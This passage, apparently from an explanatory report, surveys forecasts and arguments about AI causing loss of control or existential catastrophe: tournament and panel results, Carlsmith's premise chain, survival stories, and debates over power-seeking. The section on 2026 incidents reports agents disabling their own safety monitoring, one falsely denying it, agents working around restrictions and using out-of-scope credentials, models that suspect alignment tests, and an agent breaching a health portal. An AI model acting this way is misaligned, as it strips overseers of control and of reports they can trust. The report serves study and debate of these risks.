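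Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had each given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had written good reasons for their forecasts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Rosenberg's team found this group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

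For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online platform. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

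The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
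| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The fall from 25% to 20% was mostly not a concession to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously; OpenAI had just released GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which this definition excludes if humanity survives in reasonable numbers. That person had not necessarily become more confident that humans would stay in control.

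The two groups also disagreed about a catastrophe that could leave many survivors. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

Several of the sceptics considered themselves worried. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This is an argument from severity by someone who thinks the probability is low, but it needs a further premise, that above some threshold the probability no longer affects the right response. Expected loss alone doesn't support the argument, because it would be 25 times as large in the second case.

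Participants and organisers also looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for several years without these abilities appearing.

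Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They give an example of a fairly informative question for each side. The two questions are different, but each has a 20% chance of a "yes". For a concerned participant at 25%, a "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. For a sceptic at 1%, a "yes" would raise their estimate to 3.37% and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. Even if both answers were "yes", the concerned participant's estimate would still be higher than the sceptic's.

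The two sides mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not a strong crux for either group. News that their own peers had changed their minds would move both groups.

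The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. Participants also said when, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

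This last question is closer to loss of control than the ones about deaths. The median sceptic expected humans to lose their leading role, but not for four centuries. However, not every participant considered this loss a bad outcome, and the question didn't specify whether people could regain control.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can repeat a question and see who has changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help separate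 real changes of opinion from noise. The institute first repeated a question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, using one from 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

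| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts in which rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050 or 2100. Without an assumption about the pace of progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The paper also introduces a dashboard where AI models make such forecasts.

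The fivefold difference for 2100 is a little surprising, since the scenarios differ only until 2030 and a slow start leaves seventy years to catch up. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society and policymakers less time to adapt. Some panellists may also have taken a slow start as a sign that AI would stay weaker for decades, or a fast one as a sign that governments had failed to regulate it. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much risk society would avoid by deliberately slowing AI down.

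Forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

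Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave such an event, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Combined with the median expert's 62%, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

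The institute also asked about catastrophes of the larger size from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were also substantial.

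The entanglement argument shows why these figures are not probabilities of loss of control. "AI-related catastrophe" includes some events in which nobody loses control of an AI. If terrorists used an obedient chatbot to design a virus that killed a billion people, that would presumably count, even though the chatbot did what its users wanted. The category also leaves out some losses of control, since AI systems could take over permanently without killing a tenth of humanity. The 2% and 10% are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on the probability of loss of control.

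The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2050, and the 2026 experts gave 2%. The fall may have more to do with who took part than with any change of opinion, because the tournament's 30 or so AI experts had volunteered for a project on existential risk, while the newer panel covers AI in general.

### Predicting what other panellists will say

For one of the first questions, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The blogger titotal disputed this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showing that the two quantities are different.

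Suppose, adapting titotal's example, that a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the percentage is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute's scoring rule, based on squared error, rewards a forecaster who believes the probability is 23% for answering 36%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. The average of 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

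The institute corrected its wording but defended the format. It argued that the forecasts can be scored by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also argued that asking panellists to predict the group's view separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what he expects his colleagues to conclude. titotal doubted that one question could do this, and proposed asking for people's own probabilities as well as their predictions of the panel. For its long-run questions, the 2022 tournament had similarly asked participants for their own forecasts and then for predictions of everyone else's.

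The criticism concerned one question out of 18, although two others had similar wording. It doesn't apply to the catastrophe forecasts of 2026, for which panellists gave probabilities directly. But those forecasts can't be combined into a single figure for 2100 by weighting the 10% for rapid progress by 23% and the 2% for slow progress by 77%. The 23% is not the experts' probability of rapid progress, and the remaining 77% includes the moderate scenario, for which the 2026 results give no figure.

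## Why experts reach different probabilities

There is no record of past losses of control from which to calculate a frequency, so experts have to base their probabilities on other judgements. A common method is to multiply the probabilities of successive steps towards catastrophe. Modest disagreements about the steps can then produce a large disagreement about the result, as with Experts A and B earlier. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). AI models' answers to the same question varied much less, perhaps because the models had learned from similar text.

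Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Experts also disagree about whether early accidents would make people act in time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published one of the best-known chains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

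The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to represent what they would gain from power over people. Such a system counts as misaligned here if flaws in its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways in situations it would actually encounter. Each probability in the table assumes that all earlier premises are true.

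| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
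| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Of these figures, the 5.4% after the fifth premise is the closest to a probability of irrecoverable loss of control. The sixth premise adds only the judgement that this loss would be terrible. A few people dispute that judgement because they expect the AI systems to create a good future.

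Carlsmith had doubts about the second premise because collections of specialised tools, with no planning agent among them, might do most of the work. On the third, he expected full alignment to be very difficult, but thought it might be much easier to build a system that behaves acceptably in the situations it actually encounters. A system might pretend to be aligned, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour that testers would be looking for. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of disempowering everyone.

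He called these numbers unstable and published them mainly so that critics could say which step they disputed. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he didn't say in his note which steps had changed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier two. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which he described as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. This work had made him more pessimistic.

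### How small differences multiply

If someone gives each of six premises a 90% probability, the product is 53%. At 70% each it is 12%, and at 30% each it is 0.07%. People at 90% and 70% might both call every premise "likely", yet the first group would think catastrophe more likely than not, while the second would put it at about one in eight. A threefold difference at each step, as between 90% and 30%, becomes a 729-fold difference in the result.

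Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave his own probabilities for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He gave an 85% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070, a 95% chance that, if they did, alignment would be much harder than misalignment, and a 95% chance that misaligned systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's original figure.

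Little of that gap comes from forecasts of the technology, since Soares's 85% is only 1.3 times Carlsmith's 65%. If APS systems arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's numbers imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe and Soares's about 90%. Soares gave much better odds of avoiding catastrophe if such systems arrived later, however, and most of the hope in his 2021 estimate came from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect".

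### What a chain can miss

A chain of premises covers only the routes to catastrophe that satisfy all of them. Carlsmith acknowledges that systems lacking one or more of the three APS properties might seek power, and that developers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. His figure is therefore a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and he would have added a percentage point or two for these cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI.

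Critics also object that people treat the steps as more independent than they are. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but it is hard to imagine that they have and adjust one's beliefs accordingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, calls the resulting error the "multiple stage fallacy".

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose loss of control requires four failures, and the chance of each depends on whether alignment turns out to be hard, which has a 50% chance. If alignment is hard, each failure has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others. If it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Someone who considers the failures separately will give each one 50% and multiply to get about 6%. The correct figure is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 21%. Each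 failure is evidence that alignment is hard, so the chance of the next one rises, from 50% for the first to 68%, 76% and 79% for the others.

The number of premises in an argument also biases the estimate. Few people like to give any claim about the future a probability above 90%, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability, even if that premise is nearly certain.

Carlsmith replies that shorter arguments have the opposite fault, because they hide how many things must go wrong. Some events do require many conditions. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of what must go right, and still got about 5%. But this is a weak check, because he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions.

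### What would have to save us

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive and multiply the probabilities that each one fails.

In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the necessary research. If extremely powerful systems appear, humanity could still survive in two ways. In *alignment*, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. In *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. The table gives four of the paper's illustrative characters. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

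| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold.)

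Cappelen and colleagues use the method to shift the burden of proof, arguing that stories of survival are speculative, just as stories of destruction are. A sceptic who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work on extremely powerful systems to keep the total risk below 5%. The three philosophers think this is too confident and put the risk at 5% or more.

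Their number isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. "Destroyed" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of personal freedom, which would count as loss of control in most other discussions. Their estimate covers a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's ended in 2070.

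The long period is a large part of Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to 63% over a thousand years. The total grows this large only if the risk persists. If the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues expect danger to overtake safety repeatedly, because developers who have a safe system will use the safety margin to build a more powerful one.

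In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. For instance, humanity might survive because many powerful systems, most of them misaligned, stop one another from taking over. Adding a category for "other ways to survive" doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and chains like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, so people should use both.

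In a published reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party. The list may be incomplete, but the real reason is usually on it. They accept rivalry between AI systems as a fifth survival story, but warn that such systems might fight rather than bargain, and that aligned systems might be weaker than misaligned ones.

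The two methods correct for scenarios that people forget, but Dung's bounds hold only if the individual estimates are sound. If Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise should have been 4%, the resulting lower bound would be ten times too high.

### Individual estimates

Many prominent people give a probability without publishing the chain of reasoning behind it. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, was unusually clear about which outcomes his numbers covered. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance that AI systems would take over at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of a takeover at 11%. The 22% is one of the few published estimates of something close to loss of control itself.

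Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He combined a few estimates to reach this, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI systems or people would turn the technology against humanity. The 20% figure therefore includes deliberate misuse.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several estimates in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported a colleague who had resigned with a warning. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes its figure for Yudkowsky from a list on Wikipedia.

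| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith | May 2022 | Same | Over 10% |
| Soares | 2021 | Same | 77% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Bengio | July 2023 | A catastrophic outcome, including from misuse | About 20% |
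| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | December 2024 | Extinction from AI within 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Yudkowsky | Undated, listed in 2025 | Extinction after loss of control of superintelligence | Over 95% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

The table leans towards pessimists, because people who worry about AI are more likely to publish a number. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he discussed the subject with most were "*heavily* selected for being concerned". Prominent sceptics often give no figure. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that such probabilities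 are too unreliable to guide policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that critics have received much less attention from academics than from the press. Parts of their case therefore exist mainly in interviews and opinion pieces.

### What AI systems will be able to do

In a 2024 interview with Time, LeCun argued that large language models do not really understand the physical world and cannot plan beyond what they have learned in training. He therefore expected human-level AI to require new kinds of systems rather than just larger versions of current ones. If he is right, Carlsmith's first premise could take a long time to come true.

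In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's abilities from its power to change the world, and doubt that greater intelligence would bring unlimited power. The world may be so unpredictable, and people so stubborn, that even a perfect reasoner could do only slightly better than a skilled human at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

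Hinton replied to such optimism in a BBC radio interview in December 2024, saying that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Cappelen and colleagues add that superintelligence may not be necessary for loss of control. Millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could be enough if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and weaponry.

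Even people who expect very capable systems disagree about how suddenly the danger would appear. Soares argues that understanding 90% of how to build a destructive nanomachine doesn't let you build one that is 90% as destructive, so a system could go from harmless to overwhelming in a short step. Carlsmith points out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and that later ones improved gradually. If AI develops similarly, other people will have powerful AI by the time any one system becomes dangerous.

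The evidence on capabilities has changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. They judged that current systems could not operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would probably require. By the end of the year, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

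AI systems have done a growing share of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until the process no longer needs people. Researchers at the leading companies took this more seriously than academics did. The sample was small and not random, since 182 people received invitations and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and referrals.

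Within a year, part of this had begun. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. In November the evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

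These findings are strong evidence against the view that a technical plateau is close. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that AI research contains many checkable tasks, so progress on those may be enough to start one.

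### Whether they would resist control

LeCun considers it a fallacy that intelligent systems would want to take control. In the Time interview, he said that the smartest people are rarely the ones who most want to dominate others. In his view, people would design AI systems to serve human goals, with guardrails built in.

The pessimists' argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so a system could seek them without any desire to dominate. This would apply to what Carlsmith defines as APS systems. Developers also cannot specify a system's goals exactly. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Yudkowsky and Soares argue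 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training will similarly give a superintelligence goals nobody chose, and that its pursuit of them would kill humanity as a side effect.

Philosophers have challenged several links in this argument. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off supports fears of catastrophe. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that conflicting goals need not end in destruction. Countries often compete for power without wiping each other out, partly because a state may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

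Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflict need not lead to destruction, but they doubt that the comparison with countries is reassuring. Countries deter one another because each can do the other serious harm, and humanity might be unable to seriously harm a far more powerful AI. The way people treat AI systems could also matter, because the systems would have more reason to resist if people constantly replaced them and frustrated their goals.

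Both sides can find support in the incidents of 2026. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News reported two further cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic described similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

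A sceptic can reasonably see these agents as software that tried too hard to finish the jobs people gave it. As far as is known, none of them was trying to gain power over anyone. But a pessimist would say that instrumental convergence begins this way, with an agent removing a safeguard that stands in the way of an ordinary task. The incidents show that agents sometimes undermine oversight outside experiments designed to provoke it, but not whether more capable systems would do so on a larger scale or would have learned not to.

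Better test results are also hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will score the same as one that always behaves well. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026. The drop suggests a large improvement in alignment, but the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases. Good scores should count for less the more often models suspect tests.

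### Where people will deploy them

Even a capable, misaligned AI needs an opportunity to escape control. According to Bengio and colleagues, that opportunity depends on how critical the systems the AI works with are, what it can reach (the internet or cloud computing, for example), and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer ways to copy itself than an agent that manages a company's servers.

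Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is that organisations adopt new technology slowly when mistakes are expensive. A company would normally expect a system to handle minor tasks reliably before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misunderstood its goals would fail early. People can also limit the damage without solving alignment first, by monitoring and auditing systems and giving each one only the access it needs.

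Competition is the main reason for doubt. Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and put pressure on the rest. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted that humans would become the bottleneck in AI research and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

AI companies also differ from the slow adopters in Narayanan and Kapoor's account because they can use a new model in their own research before anyone else sees it. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if the dangerous deployment is inside an AI company.

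However, fast adoption is not the same as loss of control, and companies can withdraw access. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the incidents it disclosed in October. That response fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how ordinary controls work, but it came after Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

### Whether warnings would bring a response in time

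Carlsmith expects that AI systems will misbehave in increasingly serious ways before they can threaten humanity. People would probably contain these early failures and then change laws, products and safety practices. There are precedents. Nuclear accidents contributed to a sharp fall in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and most of the world has avoided human cloning. Carlsmith gave his fourth premise a probability of only 65% partly because he expects such warnings.

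He also describes how the process could fail. If AI speeds up AI research, a company might have only months between the first alarming failure and a system too capable to contain. Competition could discourage developers from adopting a safeguard that makes their product worse. And a misaligned system might give no early warning, behaving well for years after deployment because open resistance was not yet worth the risk.

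Cappelen and colleagues point out that if bans depend on warnings, preventing an accident can also prevent a ban. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system bypasses the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't suggest that anyone should cause or allow accidents, but they think safety advocates should prepare to use any accident that occurs to secure a ban. A ban would still be hard to maintain, since any country that refused to join would expect faster economic growth than the others.

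AI companies made some limited changes in response to the events of 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though he said that no incident had prompted the decision. Someone who trusts society to correct its mistakes can point out that both companies accepted delays despite competition, without a catastrophe forcing them to.

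Pessimists can point to slow responses. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Three months is a long time if AI research is accelerating. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

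## How far these probabilities can be trusted

In their 2024 newsletter article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities, though they don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using the forecasts. They hold that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number reached by intuition doesn't provide one. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or showing a record of good judgement, but none of these works for AI.

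### Past cases, theories and track records

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either, because there are too few for a trend line and the trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

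Past cases do give a starting point, though. In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that someone who knew nothing would have to give AI a 50% chance of destroying the world. (That is debatable, since someone who knew nothing could just as well list three outcomes and give each a third.) Hardly anyone says 50% for lack of knowledge, because everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world. AI is presumably more dangerous than many of them, but history doesn't show how much more.

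Engineers also have to judge risks without large samples. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its 1986 launch. Those engineers had somewhat better evidence than AI forecasters do, though, because they had seen damaged seals on earlier flights.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about theory is harder to answer. Their example of a sound derivation is asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing computers with the brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control. Carlsmith's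 six premises don't provide such a theory either, because every probability he multiplies is itself a judgement.

The remaining way to judge these probabilities is by the forecaster's record on other questions, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a good record on elections wouldn't show which estimate to believe.

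Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, reliably showing that this forecaster is worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

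This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because only about one event in a hundred is rare enough to make a difference, and a test made up entirely of rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives 1% to 300 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. The real obstacle is again the lack of cases similar to loss of control over AI. The test would have to use events such as dam failures, and a good score on those might not carry over to AI.

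So nobody can show that the right figure is 2% rather than 6%, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters may exaggerate it, such as selection effects in surveys of specialists, but they set aside reasons why forecasters may understate it. They justify this by placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

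### Why withholding a number does not remove it

Governments cannot avoid a decision about AI, since doing nothing is itself one of the options, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out. An invented example shows how such a decision can imply a probability. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It breaks even when

0.1 × P × $10 trillion = $10 billion

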